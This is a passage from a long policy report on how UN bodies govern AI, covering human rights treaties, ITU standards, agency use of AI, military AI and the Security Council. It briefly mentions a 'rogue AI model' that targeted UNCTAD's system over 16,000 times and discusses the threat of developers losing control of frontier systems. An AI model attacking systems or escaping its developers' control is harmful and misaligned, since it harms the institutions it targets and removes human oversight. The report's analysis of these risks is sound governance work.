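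The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, fair trials and equality before the law, whatever technology a government uses. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has joined the Covenant but is the only UN member that has not joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, while China has joined the Convention but not the Covenant. Neither country lets individuals complain to the committees that supervise UN human rights treaties.

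| Body | Who is asked to respond | What it can ask for | What happens if they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty committees | States that have joined the treaty | Regular reports, and replies to individual complaints where the state has accepted them | The committee publishes its findings |
| Human Rights Council | All states | The steps set out in a resolution, or cooperation with an inquiry | Other states may criticise them |
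| Special rapporteurs (unpaid independent experts) | States and companies | An explanation of an alleged abuse, or permission to visit a country | The rapporteur publishes the letter without a reply |
| Universal periodic review | All UN members, about every five years | A report, attendance at a public session and an answer to other states' recommendations | The Council can reschedule the session, but a state may decline any recommendation |
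| High Commissioner for Human Rights | States and companies | Changes in law or conduct, through reports and public appeals | The High Commissioner can repeat the appeal |
| B-Tech, a project of the High Commissioner's office | Companies that choose to take part | Checks on how their products affect human rights | The company can leave |

National courts can enforce the rights in the Covenant, which none of these bodies can do. Argentina gives the Covenant the same rank as its constitution, and in 2022 a judge in Buenos Aires ruled against the city's use of live face recognition to find fugitives. The city had introduced the system without the oversight that local law required. These detailed local rules made the general right to privacy easier to enforce.

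Treaty committees also publish general comments, which explain what a treaty requires. In March 2021 the Committee on the Rights of the Child wrote that states should ban the profiling of children for commercial purposes. In 2022 the EU banned online platforms from showing minors advertising based on profiling. Many other groups were also calling for such a ban, so the Committee's influence on the EU's decision is uncertain.

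The Human Rights Council has passed resolutions on privacy and new technology since well before the Assembly took up AI. In 2023 it asked the High Commissioner to map the UN's human rights work on digital technology, which initially produced another report. Campaigners cite the resolutions when calling for stricter rules. In the civil society account published by the Global Network Initiative, five coalitions cited resolutions 58/23 and 54/2 in support of a ban or moratorium on biometric mass surveillance. Resolution 58/23 concerns the protection of human rights defenders, but 54/2 set up an inquiry into the war in Sudan, so the coalitions probably meant 54/21, on privacy in the digital age.

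A special rapporteur contributed to the clearest success, a court case against the Dutch government's SyRI system, which combined personal data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In 2019 Philip Alston, then the special rapporteur on extreme poverty, sent a brief to the court in The Hague that was hearing the case. The court ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the system. The judges relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which Dutch courts can apply directly. Alston's brief mattered because it went to a court that was already hearing the case and could issue a binding ruling.

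The universal periodic review has produced much less on AI. The civil society coalitions want governments to use it to account for their AI policies, but each review covers a country's entire human rights record in a few hours. It also depends on the country under review attending. The United States did not attend its own review in November 2025, having already decided to withdraw from the Human Rights Council's work, so other governments could not question it about AI.

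### The call for a moratorium

In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until adequate safeguards exist. She also called for a ban on any system that cannot be used in line with human rights law. Her office's report recommended a pause on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that identify people by their faces.

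No intergovernmental UN body imposed a moratorium. UNESCO's member states adopted the ethics standard's sentence on mass surveillance two months later, but they had already agreed on its wording in June. The General Assembly came closest in 2024, when it called on states to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

The EU went furthest. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned social scoring and barred police from using live face recognition in public places, except in cases involving serious crimes or missing people. But the European Commission had proposed restrictions on both in April 2021, five months before Bachelet spoke. Her call gave campaigners a respected source to quote during the EU negotiations, and it is hard to show that it had any other effect.

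### B-Tech and the companies

B-Tech applies the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights to technology companies. Under those principles, governments must protect people from abuse by companies, companies should find and prevent the harm they might cause, and victims should have a remedy. Society expects companies to meet their responsibility, but the principles themselves do not make it a legal duty.

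In July 2026 B-Tech and Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy, began a project to build human rights checks into the design of AI products. The two organizations plan to publish a practical guide in early 2027, according to *Governing AI Together* (2026), the Global Network Initiative's summary of a meeting in Geneva. Industry speakers at the meeting said that human rights were moving from policy statements into the work of product teams. That is encouraging if true, but it is the companies' own description, and they did not have to name a product they had changed.

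The project focuses on products that companies build by adapting general-purpose AI systems, known as foundation models, and not on how developers train those models. At the same meeting, participants noted that start-ups depend on large technology companies for models, data and computing power. A start-up can check its hiring tool carefully, and the tool can still contain a bias or a dangerous capability that only the foundation model's developer could have removed.

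### Is existing human rights law enough?

The civil society coalitions wanted the Dialogue's co-chairs to state that international human rights law already applies to how people design, sell, use and govern AI systems. On this view, governments need to enforce the law they have. A person wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm has the same right to privacy and a fair hearing as someone wrongly accused by an official. New negotiations would take years and could leave people with less protection, as UNESCO's members showed when they stopped calling access to information a right.

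The main objection is that human rights treaties bind states, so they reach private developers only through a government that regulates them. A government that ignores a foreseeable danger from a company on its territory may break its own obligations, but someone still has to hold it to account. For frontier AI, that government is usually the United States or China, and individuals cannot file a complaint against either with a treaty committee. Even the coalitions that rely on existing law share the scientific panel's doubts about whether liability rules can hold multinational AI companies responsible. At the Geneva meeting, participants asked for explicit obligations on developers to keep their systems controllable.

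Catastrophic risk is even harder to address through complaints to the UN's human rights treaty committees. The person complaining normally has to be a victim, or about to become one, and must have tried the national courts first. If an AI model could help someone start an epidemic, there would be no identifiable victims until the epidemic began.

Supporters of existing law have a partial answer. In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, wrote that the right to life obliges states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private companies. A climate change case tested the extent of that duty in 2022, when the Committee found that Australia had failed to protect Indigenous people in the Torres Strait Islands from rising seas. It based the finding on their rights to home, family life and culture. Most members did not find a violation of the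 right to life, even though the Committee knew who the islanders were and could see the damage to their land.

A government's duty to protect life applies whatever technology threatens it, so existing law covers more than its critics suggest. But the law lacks a procedure that anyone can use before a catastrophe. UNESCO's members recommended in 2021 that developers thoroughly test systems that might endanger human rights before putting them on the market. A government could cite its duty to protect life as a reason to require such testing, but no UN human rights body can force a developer to carry it out.

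## The ITU, other UN agencies, and the UN's own use of AI

Companies follow many technical standards that no law requires, because a product that doesn't meet them may not work with other companies' products. This gives the UN's technical agencies some influence that its political bodies lack. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has the most, but its influence is strongest over AI that has to connect with other systems and weak over the safety of frontier models.

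### How the ITU makes standards

The ITU began in 1865 as a union of states that wanted to link their telegraph lines. It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. It calls its standards Recommendations. About every four years, an assembly sets questions for study groups of experts to answer, according to UKTIN's *ITU International Telecommunication Union*. An editor, called a rapporteur, turns members' written contributions into a draft.

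Only states can vote, but votes are rare. Campos (2022), in *Decision-making and collaboration in ITU-T*, a training course for study group leaders, recalled a single formal vote in more than 25 years. Most texts go through a fast procedure, in which members have four weeks to comment on a finished draft. From 2010 to 2021, about 76 per cent of these drafts drew no comments and became standards at once. Approval took ten weeks on average. About 4 per cent of drafts needed a decision at a study group meeting, where two states must object to block a text.

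Texts with consequences for policy or regulation go through a slower procedure. At least 70 per cent of the states that reply to a consultation must first agree to let the study group decide, and then any state at the meeting can block the text. The ITU therefore settles engineering questions quickly, but it handles political ones much as the General Assembly handles consensus texts. A standard for when a developer must stop training a dangerous model would certainly need the slower procedure.

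The ITU rarely votes, so a country gains more influence by sending engineers who write contributions than by having a vote. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were drafting ITU standards for facial recognition, and that many developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, someone asked Annalena Baerbock how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that she began by conceding that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states". In a study group, a country without engineers has even less influence than being one of 193 members suggests.

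### Where standards have force without law

ITU standards are voluntary until a country writes them into law. The ITU attributes the high level of compliance to the quality of the standards and to the need to keep networks connected. The second reason is probably the stronger one, since a telephone company that ignored the standards could not put its customers' calls through to other networks. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure, because they generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

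The influence of the ITU's AI standards varies by subject. A developer can build a working chatbot, for example, without consulting any ITU standard.

| Subject | ITU work | Likely cost to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| AI in communication networks | Standards for managing traffic and predicting call quality | Its equipment may not work with other makers' products |
| Marks on synthetic media | A joint project with other standards bodies | Other companies' software may not recognise its marks |
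| Identity of AI agents | A group set up in July 2026 to develop frameworks | Other systems may refuse to deal with its agents |
| Tests of AI models | Work on benchmarking in Study Group 21 | Little, unless a buyer or regulator asks for the results |
| Environmental impact | A new standard for assessing AI systems | Little, unless a law requires disclosure |

Some evidence already supports the last row. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), sent to the agency's governing council in March 2026, lists the environmental standard. In July the UN's scientific panel still found that companies had no standard way to report AI's use of energy and water. The standard may be too new, but developers also have little reason to use it.

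The ITU counts more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including unfinished ones. Many concern the use of AI to run networks. Tanner and colleagues report that Study Group 21, which deals with multimedia, is responsible for more than 150 of the ITU's AI Recommendations, and that the group's benchmarking work was the basis for a workshop on testing at the July 2026 summit. At the summit, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their capacity for evaluating models.

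Shared tests would help governments that cannot assess models themselves. But fixed tests go out of date quickly, so the ITU would probably do better to standardise how developers report their tests than the test questions. Developers would report, for example, which tools the model had and how many attempts it made.

Marking synthetic media suits the ITU better. A developer can attach a record of origin to an image or hide a watermark in it, but the mark is useful only if cameras, editing software and social networks can all read it. Content Credentials, the leading system for records of origin, comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that includes Adobe, Google and OpenAI. The ITU works with other standards bodies in this field, and their first results were two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. The ITU is therefore connecting other organisations' work more than inventing its own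 system.

The ITU's newest project covers AI agents, which increasingly act for people online. In July 2026 it announced a focus group to develop ways for people and agents to prove who they are, and to keep agents' behaviour accountable (ITU, 2026). Focus groups are open to non-members and do preparatory work for a study group, so any standard will take some time. A common form of identity could help investigators trace an agent to the company that runs it, but it would not stop an agent that avoids using it.

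### The AI for Good summits and their commission

The ITU has held its AI for Good summits since 2017, with help from about 50 other UN bodies. The summits are part conference and part trade fair, with start-up competitions, a robotics contest for young people and a film festival. The 2026 summit and a parallel forum on digital development drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

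Companies' prominent role at the summits has drawn criticism. Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, describes the censorship of Abeba Birhane's keynote at the 2025 summit. Birhane, who studies the harms of AI, told Goudarzi that companies use socially useful AI "as a shield" while supplying technology for war. Her criticism is awkward for the ITU, which depends on companies' engineers for its standards and on their money for some of its training.

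In July 2026 the ITU gave company executives a more formal role by setting up the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The commission's roughly 44 members include several heads of state and government and the heads of UN agencies. Members from industry include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the Secretary-General's Advisory Body.

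Benioff named three priorities: infrastructure, faster benefits in fields such as health and education, and trust and safety. But Carey (2026) points out in *Salesforce CEO Co-Chairs Global AI Commission* that the commission has no binding mandate. According to PaulKagame.rw, Kagame promised "tangible and practical outcomes" at its first meeting on 8 July.

Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) suggests that the commission may have the most success in bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access. The ITU's record supports this. Its coalition for connecting people passed a target of $100 billion in July 2026, while the Secretary-General was still looking for the first $3 billion for an AI fund. Companies have a reason to invest in connecting people, because every new internet user is a potential customer.

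A harder topic in ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* will be how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI. Nvidia sells most of the chips used for this computing, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power on an enormous scale. Their executives know more about the subject than almost any diplomat, but they also have the most to lose from a recommendation to spread computing power more widely.

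### What the Doha conference decided

The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. At its 2026 meeting in Doha, which ended on 27 November, governments agreed to expand the ITU's work on AI, according to Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states took part and 158 signed the Final Acts.

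Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, summarises the agreed priorities as promoting secure AI that works across different systems, supporting international standards and good practice, and helping developing countries build skills. The standards are meant to make communication technologies more efficient and resilient. Governments thus gave the ITU more AI work within its existing field, and the summary does not include testing or limiting frontier models. The ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public cannot yet check the exact wording.

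Agreement came more easily on AI than on the internet. Some proposals would have given the ITU a larger role in internet addresses and domain names, which engineers, companies, civil society and governments manage together. A group of communications administrations from former Soviet states had also prepared proposals on the opportunities and risks of AI, according to RCC (2026).

Critics of a larger role for the ITU argue that an organisation in which only states vote should not take over work that others already do well. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) makes this argument about the internet and credits the internet's success to shared management. The argument also applies to AI, because the standards bodies ISO and IEC had a committee on AI before most governments had an AI policy. Companies seek certification under that committee's standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001.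 A rival ITU standard would add cost and let companies choose the easier of the two.

The ITU replies that it works with these bodies. They publish some standards jointly, such as one for compressing images with AI, and their shared database has grown to more than 800 standards and publications. The database now also includes work from the IETF, which writes internet standards, and three other bodies, according to ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026). The reply is convincing on the charge of state control, since companies do much of the drafting and states rarely object. It is weaker on overlap, because a database helps people find competing standards but does not remove any. The ITU is most useful where a standard needs telecom operators or poorer countries' regulators to adopt it.

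### Health, jobs and children

Other agencies influence AI mainly through expertise in their own fields. In January 2024 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large models that can work with text, images and other data, with more than 40 recommendations covering uses from diagnosis to medical training. WHO recommends, for example, that governments make a regulator responsible for approving such models for health care and require independent audits after release. The guidance is most useful to health ministries without AI specialists, but WHO cannot require any ministry to follow it.

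Researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO) and a Polish institute scored nearly 30,000 work tasks by how far generative AI could perform them, and published the results in May 2025. They found that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 per cent of jobs were in the most exposed group. Women held more of those jobs than men, largely because so many do clerical work. The scores measure what AI could do in each job, so they do not predict how many people will lose their jobs. An earlier study of Latin America by the ILO and the World Bank found that poor digital access would keep millions of workers from benefiting from AI.

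UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, issued AI guidance for governments and companies in 2021 and updated it in December 2025. UNICEF asks them to protect children's data and safety and to involve children in designing AI systems that affect them. Scotland adopted the guidance in its 2021 AI strategy.

### Coordination and duplication

A working group co-chaired by the ITU and UNESCO coordinates AI work across more than 60 UN bodies. Its members wrote a paper on AI governance and the ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, and they supply information for a public catalogue of UN projects. The General Assembly has also asked the group to map the UN's training and other capacity-building on AI.

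UN bodies have cooperated well on AI and children. UNICEF, the ITU and the Committee on the Rights of the Child led the drafting of a joint statement on the subject in January 2026, and more than 60 partners signed it.

The clearest duplication is in assessments of countries. UNESCO has its readiness method, the ITU has a separate readiness framework and a survey of national AI policies, and the UN Development Programme has its own assessment. Their questions differ somewhat, but all three agencies ask about skills, infrastructure and institutions. In a small ministry, the same two officials may have to answer all of them. The agencies could share one set of basic answers and ask further questions only in their own fields.

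Each agency also has a reason to keep its own programme, because donors pay for programmes they can identify. The ITU reviewed its work in 2025, found more than 100 AI activities, and considered which to expand, keep or end. It has since asked for more money for AI. The working group can show agencies where their programmes overlap, but it cannot close any of them.

### The UN as a user of AI

The UN's catalogue listed 729 AI projects in 2025, up from 406 a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from better reporting, since the ITU's review improved its own entries. The projects vary widely. The ITU maps people whom mobile disaster warnings cannot reach, and it is working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on an AI adviser for small farmers in Lesotho. The World Food Programme uses machine learning to estimate hunger where it has no recent surveys. A mistake in such an estimate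 could send food to the wrong district, which would probably do more harm than a mistake in a chatbot for telecom officials.

In September 2022 the heads of the UN's organisations endorsed ten principles for their own use of AI. The principles draw on UNESCO's Recommendation and include avoiding harm, using AI only where it is necessary and proportionate, protecting privacy, and keeping people in charge of decisions. Organisations should also tell people when AI has informed a decision that affects their rights, assess a system's impact, and investigate any harm. In 2024 the UN's management committee added a framework for a model policy, which each organisation can adapt. The ITU, for example, has issued internal guidelines on generative AI.

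In April 2024, less than three months after issuing its guidance on large models, WHO released a health chatbot called SARAH, which showed how hard such advice is to follow. Bloomberg found that SARAH described an Alzheimer's drug as still in trials more than a year after American regulators had approved it. WHO had warned users that answers might be inaccurate, but people ask a health agency's chatbot questions because they expect to be able to trust it.

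Biometric registration of refugees is a more serious case. From 2018 the UN's refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh used fingerprints, iris scans and photographs to register Rohingya refugees who had fled Myanmar. Software that matches such scans prevents double registration and gives people without papers a way to prove who they are. But in 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had passed data on at least 830,000 refugees to Myanmar's government to check who could return. Most of the 24 refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them their data could be shared with Myanmar.

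UNHCR answered that its staff had asked for permission to share the data and had explained that refugees who refused would still get aid. Even if staff always did so, consent means little when the person asking also controls access to food and shelter. Human Rights Watch also found that UNHCR had not done a full assessment of the risks to refugees' data. Sharing the data caused more of the danger than the matching software did. It happened before the 2022 principles, which would now require an impact assessment but do not make consent in a refugee camp any freer.

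The UN follows its own advice best on openness, since it publishes a catalogue of its AI projects and few governments do. It does worst on remedies. Courts stopped the Dutch fraud-detection system and ruled against face recognition in Buenos Aires, but a refugee cannot normally sue UNHCR in a national court, because a 1946 treaty gives the UN immunity. UN organisations also largely check their own systems, and the scientific panel criticised AI companies for doing much the same. An independent office that could hear complaints from outside the UN and order an agency to stop using a system would close most of this gap.

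The UN has also been affected by an AI failure. Its trade and development body, UNCTAD, called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI told it of activity that had targeted UNCTAD's system more than 16,000 times, according to Arete News. The UN's communications chief, Melissa Fleming, called the UN a victim of "a rogue AI model". The 2022 principles do not require UN organisations to publicly report failures of their own AI systems, though the organisations' heads could adopt such a rule without a treaty.

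## Military AI and the Security Council

The General Assembly passes resolutions on military AI by large majorities, but they are not binding, and the United States and Russia now vote against them. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but either country can veto them. The UN has therefore mostly just discussed AI as a security matter. Binding rules are most likely to address dangers that all five permanent members fear from others.

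### Beyond autonomous weapons

Armed forces use AI for much more than autonomous weapons, and the Assembly took up this wider field in resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The UN General Assembly asked governments for their views on military AI with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". In practice, that covers at least five kinds of use:

- targeting support, in which software ranks possible targets and a person approves them
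- intelligence, such as searching drone video or intercepted calls
- logistics, such as predicting which engines will fail or where fuel will run short
- command, in which a system compares plans and recommends one to an officer
- nuclear warning, in which software looks for signs of an attack in radar and satellite data

Among military uses of AI, logistics causes the least concern, while targeting support causes much more because a person's approval can become a formality. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target that an AI system suggested. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts checked targets independently. A ban on autonomous weapons would probably not affect such a system, since a person still gives the order.

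Officers have very little time to judge whether a warning of nuclear attack is real. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged within minutes that it was a false alarm. A better system might not have made the mistake, but an officer would find it harder to overrule a system that was almost always right.

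Resolution 79/239 covers the whole life of a military AI system, from design and testing to sale, use and decommissioning. It therefore covers a government that exports targeting software, even if that government never uses the software.

### The Assembly's resolutions on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two international summits on responsible military AI, led the 2024 resolution. Not every UN member had attended those summits. According to the UN General Assembly, 22 states sponsored the draft of 16 October 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France.

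In the resolution, states affirmed that existing international law applies to military AI, encouraged one another to discuss the subject, and asked the Secretary-General for a report, but they agreed to no new prohibition. They were fairly frank about the risks, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war, and the spread of the technology to armed groups.

In the First Committee, 165 states voted in favour and only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations. Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The UN General Assembly's record shows that the plenary adopted the text on 24 December by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

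In mid-2025, Guterres published the first report by a Secretary-General on military AI. He recommended that states start a dedicated process open to all of them. In resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, states agreed to a smaller step, a three-day informal exchange in Geneva. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs was to write a "factual summary" for the First Committee, so governments would not have to negotiate conclusions.

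The United States had sponsored the first resolution but opposed the second, objecting even to a three-day meeting. Klare reports that the American delegation saw it as the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The objection was partly about what might follow the meeting. The Netherlands, which introduced the text with 63 co-sponsors, had set no fixed endpoint for the discussions, according to the United Nations transcript. The lack of an endpoint made the proposal easier for most governments to accept, but it also gave the United States a reason to distrust it.

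The table shows the Assembly's plenary votes. The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Permanent Council members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | Russia |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
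| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States |

Few other states followed the American reversal. Israel and Burundi, which had neither opposed the military AI text nor abstained in the 2024 committee vote, joined the opponents in 2025. Argentina began abstaining, while Ethiopia and Syria stopped. Support rose by eight votes between the two plenaries, but the increase means little because the first vote took place on Christmas Eve and the text had already won 165 votes in committee. Among the permanent members, China, France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained.

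The Geneva exchange took place on 15–17 June 2026, three weeks before the Global Dialogue met in the same city to discuss civilian AI. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), it was the first meeting on military AI under UN auspices, and both states and non-governmental organisations took part.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the draft of a third resolution, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. That sounds more lasting than an informal exchange, but it may still produce no rules.

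### AI in nuclear command

The 2025 resolution on nuclear weapons divided states differently. Its main demand, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is that until states eliminate nuclear weapons, they should maintain "human control and oversight" over the systems that command these weapons, including systems that use AI.

Six of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted against the text: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic joined them. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it. The 44 abstentions probably included many countries that rely on American nuclear protection.

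In 2022 the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. All four governments had accepted the central idea before the Assembly voted, so the vote makes them look more willing to hand nuclear decisions to machines than they are.

The wording is one likely reason for the opposition. The earlier promises concerned the decision to launch, while the Assembly asked for human control over entire systems of command, control and communications. A government could plan to use AI to sort radar signals and still leave the launch decision to its president. Nuclear powers also tend to resist any Assembly instructions about their arsenals. An agreement among them on human control is therefore more realistic than the vote suggests, though they would probably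 want to write it themselves.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for more than a decade under a treaty with 128 members, any of which can block an agreement. In September 2026 the talks produced a consensus document that could lead to rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed starting formal negotiations. The treaty's review conference in November agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. That autumn, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

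### The Security Council's debates

The Council can hold a meeting on AI even if a permanent member objects, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. This helps explain why the Council has produced many more speeches on AI than decisions.

The United Kingdom called the first meeting, on 18 July 2023, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. Guterres spoke first and supported creating a new UN body for AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned against leaving the development of AI to companies alone. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI.

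China wanted the UN to coordinate rule-making on AI. The United States warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people. Russia doubted that enough was known about AI to treat it as a threat to international stability, and questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss it. The Council took no decision. Three months later, Guterres set up his Advisory Body, which did not require a Council decision.

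At the American-led meeting on 19 December 2024, the outside speakers were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. LeCun argued for open models that every country could adapt, and Li for public investment in research. Secretary of State Antony Blinken promoted voluntary commitments on military AI and criticised governments that use the technology for repression. China complained about barriers to technology, less than three weeks after the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports. Russia preferred to leave military AI to the talks in Geneva. Five days later, with American support, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, which it had negotiated separately.

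South Korea's president chaired the open debate that began on 24 September 2025. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Yejin Choi briefed the members. Choi was concerned that only a few countries and companies could build advanced AI, while Bengio focused on its dangers and on how to verify agreements. The British deputy prime minister, David Lammy, described both the risks of AI and its possible benefits for peacekeeping. China again supported a leading role for the UN. The United States replaced Russia as the permanent member most sceptical of international action on AI when Michael Kratsios rejected global governance.

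On 24 November 2026 the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres warned that AI was already shaping decisions about whom to kill, was spreading falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, and had set off a race for technology, minerals and energy. He called the use of AI in nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe" and again asked for common baselines for frontier systems.

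India's ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, also wanted human oversight of AI in war, but thought the technology could help prevent war. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that AI tools and satellite images could help the UN anticipate crises. The Council has more freedom to act here, because it sets the mandates of UN peacekeeping missions and its members do not first have to agree on rules for their own armies. In 2021, it recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for peacekeepers. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that a UN review in July 2026 made closing the missions' technology gap a priority.

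An informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November 2026. It resembles the working group that Zeng suggested more than three years earlier. The group gives diplomats a regular place to learn about AI between debates, but because it is informal, it cannot make binding decisions.

### What the Council could order

Once the Council declares a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, it can require every state to change its laws or freeze a company's assets. Because the Charter does not limit this power to armies or to wars already under way, the Council could declare that the theft of a dangerous AI model, or the loss of control over one, threatened the peace.

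The best model for a general rule is resolution 1540. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology abroad. It imposed three main duties on all states:

1. They must not help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons.
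3. They must secure the materials involved and control their export and movement across borders.

The Council set up a committee to follow progress and asked states to report to it. More than 180 have reported at least once. The committee has no inspectors, and many poorer states have lacked the staff to carry out every duty. But the resolution required all UN members to act at once, which a treaty could not have done.

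A similar resolution on AI could require states to make it a crime to supply terrorists with a model built to design weapons. It could also require states to make developers protect their most capable models from theft and report serious incidents to the government. The Council would direct these duties to states, which would have to impose them on companies in their territory.

Resolution 1540 may already cover some AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. Its duties extend to technology with that potential use if a treaty or a national control list includes it. A government could add the weights of certain AI models (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to its list without a Council vote. The United States introduced export controls on some weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. Differences between national lists would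 also leave large gaps.

### Why the veto makes a rule on frontier developers unlikely

The permanent members could accept resolution 1540 partly because it did not limit their own weapons. It restricted terrorists and smugglers, whom none of them wanted to protect. A limit on frontier AI would mainly affect American and Chinese companies that their governments regard as sources of wealth and military power.

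Either government could veto the draft. The Charter requires a state to abstain when it is a party to a dispute that the Council is trying to settle peacefully, but this rule does not apply to binding measures against a threat to the peace. The United States could therefore veto such measures even if the threat came from an American company. In practice, diplomats would probably drop the draft before a vote.

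A rule that treated American and Chinese companies equally would remove one objection, but each government would still need to know that the other was complying. The Council could create an inspection body, as it did for Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, but the United States and China could each veto the proposal. Iraq had no veto and had just lost a war.

Some countries without a veto would object too. In 2004, India and others were uneasy about 15 states making general law for the rest of the world. This objection would be stronger for AI, because many governments that want UN rules want the General Assembly to make them.

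### When the permanent members agree

Despite the veto, the Council has adopted binding rules when its permanent members feared the same thing. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the 9/11 attacks, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. Such cooperation can also survive a breakdown in relations. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council extended the mandate of the 1540 committee for ten years.

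The five permanent members show some signs of a shared interest in AI. All of them have helped to fund a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened in the summer of 2026. In October it announced work on armed groups' misuse of AI, along with voluntary guidelines for the defence industry, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's head, Robin Geiss, also pointed to a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other of AI problems that could threaten national security. These governments evidently see some risks they cannot deal with alone, although funding research is much easier than accepting a legal duty.

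Terrorists' use of AI is the most promising subject for a resolution, though even there the wording is difficult. For the 25th anniversary of the 9/11 attacks, the Council prepared its first formal statement on terrorism in five years. The talks were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) for that day. Such statements are not usually binding, and members would argue harder over a binding resolution.

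A resolution modelled on 1540 would also do more about misuse than about loss of control. It could make it harder for a terrorist group to steal a model, but it would not stop a licensed company from training a system it could not control. To prevent that, the permanent members would have to see their own developers as a possible source of danger. The Hugging Face breach did not persuade them, perhaps because the damage was small and both companies had American roots.

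An accident that harmed several permanent members might change their minds quickly, as the September 11 attacks did in 2001. Diplomats would then have little time to decide which systems to cover, what to require of developers and how to check compliance. The Council's new expert group could work on those questions beforehand without committing any permanent member to a vote.

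## How UN texts treat catastrophic risk from frontier AI

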